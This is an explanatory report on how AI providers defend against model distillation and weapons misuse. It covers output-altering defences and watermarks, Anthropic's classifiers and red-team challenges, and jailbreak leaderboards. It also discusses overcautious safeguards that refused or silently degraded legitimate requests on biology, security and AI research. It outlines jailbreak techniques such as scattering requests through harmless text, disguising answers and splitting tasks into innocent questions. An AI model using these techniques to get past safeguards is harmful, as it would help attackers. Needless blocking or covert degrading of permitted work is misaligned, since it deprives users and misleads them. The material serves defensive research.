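student's accuracy after normal answers − student's accuracy after altered answers > δ

teacher's accuracy before altering − teacher's accuracy after altering ≤ ε

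Here δ is a large drop and ε is a small one. Both conditions can hold because readers mostly want a correct result, while a student model is trained to make every token of the answer more likely, so it imitates the reasoning as closely as the result. If a provider hides its model's reasoning traces, it can alter only the text that customers still see, such as summaries and worked explanations.

### Antidistillation sampling

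In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, which changes how the teacher picks each token. The provider doesn't know which model the copier is training, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy.

1. Before answering any customers, the provider works out which small change to the proxy's parameters would most increase its errors on a set of test problems.
2. While the teacher writes, the software compares the normal proxy with a copy that has been nudged in that harmful direction. If the damaged copy finds a token more likely than the normal proxy does, training on that token would push a student towards the damage.
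3. The software adds this estimate of harm to the token's score and draws the next token as usual.

In symbols, for a token v:

harm(v) ≈ [log P_damaged(v) − log P_proxy(v)] / ε

new score(v) = log P_teacher(v) / T + λ × harm(v)

In these formulas, ε is the size of the nudge, T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose T is 1, the teacher's probabilities for "so", "then" and "hence" are 50%, 40% and 10%, and λ times the harm is 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The new probabilities are 21%, 47% and 32%. A reader would hardly notice this change, but in a calculation the token that harms the student may be a wrong digit.

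*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman, Savani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much altering answers lowered scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and the student was Llama 3.2 3B. At the weakest of three settings, the student lost 4.7 percentage points and the teacher lost 6.9. At the strongest, the student lost 6.6 and the teacher lost 20. Honest customers, who use the teacher, therefore lost more points than the copier did, and some of the altered reasoning was ungrammatical.

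Another 2025 method, defensive output generation (DOGe), retrains the teacher's final layer to make its answers harder to learn from. Ma and colleagues point out that the retrained model gives these altered answers to every user, so a provider that wanted to target only suspected copiers would have to run a second version of the model.

### Deleting the turning points

A copier who notices the alteration can discard the data or switch accounts. The agencies say that the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Hartman and colleagues therefore looked for a change that is harder to notice, and began with some theory. If a provider adds random noise of variance σ² to the scores of k tokens, the expected difference between the normal and altered text, on a standard measure called KL divergence, is at most

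k σ² / 2

Altering 20 tokens instead of 1,000 lowers this limit fiftyfold, so a defence should change a few tokens that matter a lot. Earlier research found that a small share of the sentences in a reasoning trace has an outsized influence on the final answer. These are mostly sentences that state a plan or express doubt about earlier work, such as "Wait, I made a mistake".

TraceGuard finds likely examples by looking for sentences that start with words such as "Wait" or "Hmm", and deletes up to a set number of them. It needs no proxy or extra training, and it does not change the final answer. The table compares it with antidistillation sampling on MATH.

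| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 20.9% |
| Antidistillation sampling, weakest setting | 60.0% | 16.2% |
| Antidistillation sampling, strongest setting | 46.9% | 14.3% |
| TraceGuard, up to 10 sentences | 66.9% | 18.2% |
| TraceGuard, up to 50 sentences | 66.9% | 15.8% |

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, deleting up to 50 sentences cut the same student's accuracy from 49.2% to 38.2%, while deleting up to 10 made almost no difference.

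At the stronger settings, the deletions are not sparse. A limit of 50 sentences removed 35% of the text on MATH. The theory covers noise and random deletions, but not the loss of whole sentences. The shortened traces kept most of the original vocabulary but were less predictable to another language model than the originals. A copier could also count how often "Wait" appears, since reasoning models use it often.

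TraceGuard never changes the answer, so the teacher's accuracy stays the same, but honest users still lose something. It removes the sentences that express doubt about an agent's work, which someone supervising the agent wants to see.

### Rewriting the reasoning

Ma and colleagues had a second model rewrite each trace. The rewriter has to keep the answer correct and the text coherent while making the reasoning worse to learn from. The researchers first wrote the instruction for this themselves, then automated the search for a better one:

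1. A language model proposes several versions of the instruction.
2. The rewriter applies each version to a set of traces.
3. The researchers train small proxy students on the results and measure how far their accuracy falls.
4. The language model sees these scores and proposes new versions.

The teacher was the same DeepSeek model that Hartman and colleagues used, and the students were two small Llama models and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The best instruction reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3% and left students below 20% on both MATH and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Stronger students lost more accuracy. Paraphrasing the altered traces before training lowered their accuracy further, because it did more damage to the structure of the reasoning.

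The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. But the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, has about 17 times as many parameters as the teacher. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to correct it, and would have to pay for a second model to process every protected answer. Accuracy was also measured only on final answers. Reasoning optimised to teach poorly may serve a human student badly if they want to learn the method rather than copy the result.

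### Watermarks that pass to the student

A watermark lets the provider recognise a copied model later, but does not stop the copy from working. It has one advantage against the campaigns of 2026, which is that several of the accused companies publish their models for anyone to download and test.

Ma and colleagues used their rewriter to insert a secret trigger and a matching response into 10% of the traces. A student trained on these traces learns to associate the two. To test a suspect model, the provider sends it the trigger and checks for the response. With five test questions, the researchers recognised students based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B in at least 98% of trials, but Llama-3.2-3B in only 55%. With twenty questions, they recognised all three at least 99% of the time. The false alarm rate never exceeded 2%. Filtering or paraphrasing the traces did not remove the association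 and made the students less accurate. The teacher's accuracy did not fall, but one in ten traces sent to honest customers would contain an irrelevant statement.

Statistical watermarks slightly shift a model's word choices rather than inserting anything. At each step, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to mark part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as favoured, and slightly raises the scores of those tokens. In 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 250 will be favoured by chance. If a suspect model produces 300, chance is a poor explanation, because a count that high would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 tries. When a student model trained on marked text also prefers the favoured tokens, researchers call the effect radioactivity.

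### The October 2026 benchmark

Each of these results comes from researchers testing their own method under conditions they chose. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction attacks and ten defences under common conditions. The defence tests used Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B as the student, and gave the copier 1,000 queries.

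The defences were tested against three of the attacks. In direct copying, the student imitates the teacher's answers to a fixed list of questions. In the follow-up attack, the copier starts with a few questions and builds others from templates and the teacher's replies. In preference training, the student learns by direct copying, then learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The table shows how each alteration changed the student's average accuracy on six tests, in percentage points.

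| Attack | Accuracy without a defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | 57.6% | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Follow-up questions | 63.3% | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Preference training | 57.7% | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Only trace rewriting lowered accuracy under all three attacks, and never by more than 0.8 points. The one clear success was antidistillation sampling against the follow-up attack. The watermarks in the same study, which are not meant to affect accuracy, changed it by −0.3 to +0.7 points. Five of the nine changes in the table are no larger than that, so they may be noise.

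A loss of less than a point is hard to reconcile with the 61.3% that Ma and colleagues reported, but the two experiments used different tasks. Ma and colleagues taught small models mathematics from long reasoning traces and then tested them on mathematics. In the benchmark, 80% of the questions came from general chatbot conversations, and the student may have had little to learn. In a related test with Llama models, direct copying gave an accuracy of 60.7% after 100 answers, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. When students gain almost nothing from copying, altering the answers can't make much difference. Neither experiment resembles a campaign that collects millions of coding sessions to train a large model, and the benchmark did not measure how much the defences harmed honest users.

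All three watermarks in the benchmark failed. Antidistillation fingerprinting produced no signal under two of the attacks, and GINSEW, which hides a wave pattern in the teacher's token probabilities, left only a tiny one. The radioactivity test's failure was more worrying because, under the follow-up attack, it flagged a student that had trained only on unmarked answers. That student's result had about a one in 38 million probability of arising by chance, almost the same as for a student trained on marked answers. A provider relying on this test could have confidently accused an innocent developer. Liu and colleagues did not test the trigger watermark from the trace-rewriting study, which had the best results of any.

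They tried two adaptive attacks on the watermarks, rewording the answers before training either with a paraphrasing model or by translating them into French and back. There was little to remove, since the marks had hardly reached the student. But paraphrasing lowered the student's accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 points and translation by 5.2 to 11.4, and both made its answers much less like the teacher's. A copier who removed a working watermark this way could therefore still end up with a worse model. The researchers did not try rewording against the three defences meant to make answers less useful.

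The tenth defence, DuFFin, leaves the answers unchanged and checks whether a suspect model answers a set of test questions as the teacher does. It did worse than guessing, giving an extracted student a higher score than an unrelated model in only two of twelve comparisons.

The remaining three defences were query detectors, which are relevant because a provider has to identify a copier before it can alter that copier's answers. The detector that Liu, Guo and Dong published in June caught every batch of follow-up queries but no batch of direct-copying queries. Each batch held only 50 queries, compared with 1,500 in the June experiments, which makes detection much harder. Adapted versions of the older detectors did no better overall. SEAT caught all the follow-up batches and 5% of the direct-copying ones, while PRADA caught none of the follow-up batches and 5% of the direct-copying ones. Two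 of the three detectors raised no false alarms, but they were tested on only four honest batches, so their true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 50%.

The follow-up attack was thus the only one that antidistillation sampling clearly hindered and the only one that the detectors reliably caught. A provider that caught it could have closed the account, which would have hindered the copier far more than the 3.5-point loss did.

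Some copying also leaves little text to alter. DeepSeek had Claude grade other models' answers, and a grade may be a single number. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained student models to reproduce the scores that models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 give, and they report that their method withstood both altered outputs and watermarks.

### Claude Fable's unannounced safeguards

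Anthropic had already tried silent alteration, for a different purpose, when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the passage about it from the system card, the technical document published with the model.

Anthropic announced safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a classifier flagged a request in these areas, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable, and the user was notified. A fourth safeguard covered work on building leading language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the user would not know. Anthropic listed three ways of doing this: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote, and applying a small amount of extra training.

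Anthropic disclosed the policy in the system card, which estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The policy was easy to miss because the launch announcement left it out. Anthropic did mean to keep secret whether the safeguard had acted on a particular request. The affair is therefore evidence about how customers react to silent alteration, but not about silently altering answers to suspected distillers, because Anthropic had chosen to inform them.

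Anthropic's reasons were that Fable might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards, and that the company's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. Critics objected to both the scope of the restriction and the secrecy. Much AI safety research involves training and modifying language models, so it resembles the restricted work. The essayist asked friends in the field whether their work would trigger the safeguard. Almost none could tell, and they were extremely hesitant to use Fable.

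A silent safeguard can spoil research even if it rarely acts. If an experiment fails, the researcher can't tell whether the idea was wrong or the safeguard had weakened the model's answers. Someone measuring Fable's ability to do such work could publish a figure that was too low and never learn why. Customers outside the 0.03% have the same doubt because they can't know they are outside it.

Secrecy also makes the safeguard harder to correct. Customers complain when they are wrongly refused, and the essay credits such complaints with making Anthropic's earlier classifiers more accurate. A provider that hears no complaints may conclude that its detector makes no mistakes. Secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to notice if the provider gradually widened the restriction.

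### What a visible block tells an attacker

The argument for altering answers without telling the user is that announcing a block helps the attacker. An attacker learns from each notice that a wording failed, and can keep changing it until no notice appears. Automated jailbreak methods work this way, and some need to know only whether the classifier flagged each attempt. A slightly worse answer gives no such clear signal.

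A copier can still detect some alterations by measuring accuracy. The weakest setting of antidistillation sampling cut the teacher's accuracy on MATH from 66.9% to 60.0%. A copier would need to send about 760 problems with known answers through the suspected account, and the same number through a clean one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size at the usual 5% significance level. At the earlier rate of 800 answers a minute, that takes about a minute per account. A single refusal is quicker to notice, but 760 problems are a tiny fraction of a campaign of 13 million exchanges. This test would not detect trace rewriting or TraceGuard, because they leave the answers correct, so the copier would have to examine the reasoning or train a student on it.

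Readers of the essay argued about the same point. One expected Chinese developers to recognise the degraded answers within hours, while individual users, who lack the resources to investigate, would remain misled. Another replied that anyone who had never seen Fable's full ability at this work would have nothing to compare the answers with. That reply is stronger for Fable than for distillation, because Anthropic restricted a subject for everyone, whereas the agencies want providers to alter answers for particular suspects, who can compare them with the answers another account receives.

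The essay also argues that if silence really makes a safeguard harder to defeat, it is odd that Anthropic didn't use it in its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful jailbreak could do more harm.

By 11 June, Anthropic had reversed the policy. Opus 4.8 now answered the restricted requests, and users received a notice, as they did in the other three areas. One commenter on the essay said the change had brought a much higher rate of false positives, which Anthropic hoped to reduce. Another had already run into one when they asked Fable to check and correct the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper and Opus 4.8 took over. They wrote that the work was good enough that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

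## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the defence against weapons misuse

Someone who wants help making a weapon needs far fewer answers than someone copying a model, so the provider has to block nearly all such answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

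Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly every question in a forbidden area. A novice trying to make a weapon has to complete many steps and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so they need a method that produces detailed, accurate answers nearly every time. This reasoning is weaker for an expert stuck on one step, who may need only a single good answer.

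### Written rules and two classifiers

The system starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. It allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers turn these rules into training data for the classifiers:

1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
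2. Software translates and rewords the examples and recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invents further attacks.
4. The researchers add a large pool of harmless requests, so that the classifiers learn what to leave alone.

If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new data without collecting examples of people trying to make weapons.

One classifier checks the request. The other reads the answer as the model produces it, without seeing the request. After every token it estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer at the first token t for which

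P(finished answer is harmful | first t tokens) > threshold

Users see each word as it appears, so the classifier has to stop a harmful answer early. But it gives a new score at every token, and a single high score ends the answer, so each token is another chance for a false alarm. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the classifier partly on the highest score it had given so far, since that score decides whether an answer gets through.

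### The invited red team

Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants through the bug bounty company HackerOne to attack a prototype, and 183 of them actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

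An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions by this standard, although nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained more than five answers, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in all, about $20 per estimated hour of work. The researchers acknowledge that a bigger incentive might have produced stronger attacks.

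The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored points because of their length. One report seemed to answer all ten questions, but this was because a programming error in the surrounding software let the user receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. The results also depended on the choice of questions, since the hardest was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than thirty.

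The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. The exercise showed that classifiers could withstand a determined attack if the provider disregarded the effect on other users.

### Automated tests of a usable version

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that a company could deploy. They based the classifiers on a smaller and cheaper model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added many more categories of permitted content and reset the thresholds. This version covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page about the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

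The classifiers required 23.7% more computation. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

The automated attempts included techniques that were not in the classifiers' training data, but the set of attempts was fixed. A person can look at a refusal and try a different approach, so Anthropic next invited the public to try to get past the classifiers.

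### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the new classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and they received automatic feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to succeed on all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

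Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed every level in the first five days. Four people did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000. The participant count equals the number of people who passed the first level, so it may leave out those who failed.

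The result is compatible with the invited exercise, in which testers found no universal jailbreak. If testers find one per 3,700 hours on average, a group has a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The prototype also refused far more, and its testers got less feedback.

Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. A real attacker has no grader and can check an answer only by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week-long challenge, whereas on a live service it could investigate users who set them off repeatedly and retrain the classifiers if it found a flaw. Both points are fair, but a live service is open to attack for months rather than a week.

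### The two-stage successor

Later tests exposed a weakness in checking requests and answers separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get a forbidden request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless material. Attackers could also have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier could not recognise it without seeing the request.

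Such tricks make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49.0%. The gap between these reduced scores concerned the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers the model's performance less.

Their first fix was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It resisted attacks better but used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so they looked for a way to decide, using little compute, which exchanges needed it.

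The solution was a probe, a very small classifier that uses the model's own internal calculations. At each token, Claude computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds them up:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w the weights and b a constant. Claude has already computed a, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, an open model. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

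The data used to train the probe labelled only whole conversations as harmful or harmless, but many harmful conversations begin innocently. An ordinary training method would have taught the probe to give innocent beginnings a middling score, because they occur in both kinds of conversation. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most suspicious, so that it could treat the beginning as harmless and react when the conversation turned harmful. They also averaged its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

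In the final system, the probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges the system uses a weighted average:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it only passes exchanges on to the next stage. The two parts work better together than either does alone because they make different mistakes.

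The table compares four designs. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight questions. The compute figures are relative to the oldest design.

| Design | High-risk flaws | Red-team requests | Flaws per million requests | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
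| Exchange classifier alone | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic, the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model, down from 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The gain in security is less certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one high-risk flaw they found took 30 hours. If the system had been no better than the oldest design, 198,000 requests would have turned up 3.7 flaws on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the version with two classifiers in stages, using automated tools and substantial effort.

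Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. These rates are not directly comparable, because the first came from a sample of conversations and the second from a month of individual queries in December 2025, and a conversation can contain many queries. In the researchers' comparison, the old design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the fall was about a third. Two of the other designs refused less traffic than the final one.

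### How filters and account bans depend on each other

A person searching for a jailbreak usually fails many times first, and the provider can use each blocked request as evidence against the account. Participants in the public challenge averaged nearly 900 chats each, and none lost access for being blocked.

Suppose a search produces b blocked requests, the provider closes an account after m of them, and each new account costs c dollars. The search then costs

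c × b / m

dollars in accounts alone. Red-teamers needed 198,000 requests to find one high-risk flaw in the final system. If the filter had blocked half of them and Anthropic had closed each account after ten blocks, they would have used up 9,900 accounts. At the $5 per account assumed earlier, that is about $50,000, and at $50 it is about $500,000. A better filter raises b, and stricter identity checks raise c.

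Providers base bans on the filter's blocks, so its mistakes can get harmless accounts banned. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a company that sends 20,000 harmless requests a month can expect ten blocks, the same number that closes an attacker's account in this example. A provider has to consider what share of an account's requests it blocked and what the blocked requests were about. Even then, a toxicology laboratory will look more suspicious than most customers.

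Bans also do little once somebody has found a method that gets past the classifier. Anyone who learns it can use it without having requests blocked, and the provider then has to retrain the classifier. An attacker may also use somebody else's account. In the September threat report mentioned earlier, Anthropic describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who took API keys from companies they had broken into. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing the account would have stopped them, but it would also have cut off the company whose key they had stolen.

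### The misuse that Anthropic found in 2026

The same report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including biological misuse and the development of conventional weapons, and Anthropic chose them as the most notable cases it had found.

Its cyber cases show what people did with models that had weaker safeguards than Fable. One operator, whose activity Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator's AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until it went undetected. A ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

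These operators used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which it credits to safeguards that greatly reduce those models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. That is encouraging, but the public had access to Fable for only about nine weeks of the nine months, and Anthropic can report only what it noticed. The attackers may also have found the older models good enough.

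### Comparing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also checks content in two stages. A fast classifier flags content about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines the flagged content. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreak attempts instead of topics. A topic filter doesn't need to recognise the jailbreak technique, but it also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second stage.

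Until 2026, companies mostly compared their new models' results with those of their own older models. In July of that year, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, ran the same attacks against four companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI defined a universal jailbreak as a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

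| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |

The exact figures for the two weaker models come from FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which also sets out a minimum standard for every leading model. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that other developers already use, so known fixes exist for any company that falls short.

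The $14,000 is an estimate of what an attack using FAR.AI's tools might cost, and a skilled attacker could spend less. For some models, expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. An organised group could also easily afford $14,000. The comparison between companies is more useful than the amounts, because someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok next.

For the models current in December, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a weapon:

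| Model tested in November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's model was again easier to break than OpenAI's, though the difference was much smaller than in July. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success in biology after 11 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 24 on GPT-6.2 Astra. But one success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these numbers can't show whether Google has fixed the weakness that FAR.AI found.

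Much of the disagreement between such tests comes from how they define success. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at the network company Cisco got past the filters of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. A test that counts any forbidden information as a success will produce a far higher success rate than one that requires detailed answers to eight questions in a row.

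### Expert hours as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one in every system they have tested. But the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that it rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

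Seven hours of work would hardly stop a determined group with the right skills. It is a much bigger obstacle for the novices Anthropic's system is meant to stop, because few of them could do what AISI's specialists do in that time. The time needed to get past the system therefore depends on who is trying. Any measurement of it also goes out of date, because attackers can get help from other AI models, as some of Anthropic's invited red-teamers did in their two-month exercise.

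The improvement was also uneven. Davies, who works at AISI, found that getting a model to help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones, since their developers can't force users to run a filter or close users' accounts. More capable models were not much safer, as general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI thinks the differences usually reflect how much effort and money a company has put into its defences, an explanation that fits the FAR.AI results.

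### Requests that look harmless one at a time

A person can also avoid asking for anything forbidden by splitting a harmful task into questions that each look innocent, as some of the invited red-teamers did. An exchange classifier helps when the questions appear in one conversation, but it can't connect questions from different conversations, accounts or companies. If the provider made it strict enough to block each question, it would also block students and technicians who ask the same things for ordinary reasons.

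Sharma and colleagues offer a reason for some optimism. Their most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If a process has N steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting full detail on each, the chance of getting it on all of them is

0.6^N

For ten steps that is 0.6%, and for twenty about 0.004%. The researchers call their model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker who fails on four steps can look for them in a textbook, ask an expert or try a less protected model. The calculation is most convincing when the hardest steps are the ones the filter protects best and no other source explains them. For that reason, the researchers advise testers to choose questions that a real attacker would need answered.

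Anthropic says that some of Fable's defences also analyse patterns of use retrospectively, which could connect requests that seemed harmless when the classifier checked them. A provider can then ban the user or report them to the authorities, but by then the user already has the answers.

### Fable 5 and the cost of caution

The same problem is worse in security work, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set Fable's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, creating what it calls a "safety margin". Most jailbreaks unlock only a narrow range of behaviour, so someone who gets slightly past the classifiers usually reaches material in this margin rather than the dangerous material beyond it.

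The margin did not keep Fable 5 available after Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the government feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

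Anthropic considered the bypass minor because every other model it tested on the same task, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is a sensible way to judge severity, since a jailbreak adds little danger if it enables only what weaker models can already do. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models it used, two of them from OpenAI and one from Moonshot.

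The fix was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted its controls on 30 June.

The episode showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, proposed scoring each one on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others can find the method. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first point. In November the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, proposed a similar rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares that rating to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws.

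The caution affected biologists and doctors too, because Fable's biology classifier often passed harmless questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly for everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. If the update let no dangerous requests through, at least that share of the earlier switches had been false alarms. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that virology and toxicology remained restricted, so the update helped virologists and toxicologists less. Constantin reports that chatbot safeguards had even blocked the CDC, America's public health agency.

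### Access for verified professionals

One answer is to give vetted professionals a model with fewer restrictions. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Partners can look for flaws in their own software without a classifier interrupting them, while Anthropic can keep a wide safety margin for everyone else.

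Such programmes favour large, established organisations. A hospital researcher or an independent security tester may do equally legitimate work but find it harder to prove. Governments can also influence who gets access. Anthropic restored Mythos to some American organisations only after the US government approved it on 26 June, and continued negotiating access for other partners. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the government also decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

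Verification also makes approved accounts worth stealing, because whoever controls one doesn't need a jailbreak. If the ShinyHunters affiliates had stolen a key approved for security work, their activity would have been harder to notice, since the real owner would also have had reason to probe networks and write exploits. Providers therefore have to keep monitoring verified accounts for changes such as a new location, unfamiliar targets or a sudden rise in use.

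## How red-team exercises are scoped for privacy and security

Red-teamers do many of the things that providers ban other customers for, so they agree on a scope with the provider before they start. The scope sets out what the team may attack, what access it has and what happens to anything it finds. Readers of the results also need this information to judge how much weight to give a report that found no problems.

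Companies call very different exercises red-teaming. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent examples and concluded that the practice can be valuable, but that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater". They wrote a list of questions to help people plan an exercise.

### What a scope records

For privacy and security, these decisions affect the result most:

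| Decision | Example | What it does to the result |
|---|---|---|
| What the exercise protects | Patient records | A clean result says nothing about anything else, such as the model's parameters |
| The attacker's access and query budget | One ordinary account, 10,000 requests | Someone with fifty accounts or a copy of the model may still succeed |
| Which defences are on | Output filter on, account bans off | The team tests the filter but not the provider's ability to stop a persistent attacker |
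| What counts as success | 50 tokens copied exactly | Near copies and short leaks count as failures |
| What happens to real personal data | Stop at the first real record | The team can prove that a leak exists but can't measure how often it happens |
| Who is told, and when | The provider first, the public after 90 days | If the provider can block publication, outsiders can't tell a clean result from a suppressed one |

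Teams can switch off the output filter to learn what the model has memorised and what would leak if the filter failed. They can also suspend bans, which lets them keep searching and find more flaws for the same money but doesn't show that a real attacker could have kept going. In Anthropic's public challenge, for example, nobody lost access for failed attempts.

A red-team exercise has to define success according to the harm it is testing for. The 50-token standard that researchers applied to ChatGPT would be far too high for medical records, because a name and a diagnosis can take up fewer than ten tokens.

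### How Microsoft and OpenAI choose what to test

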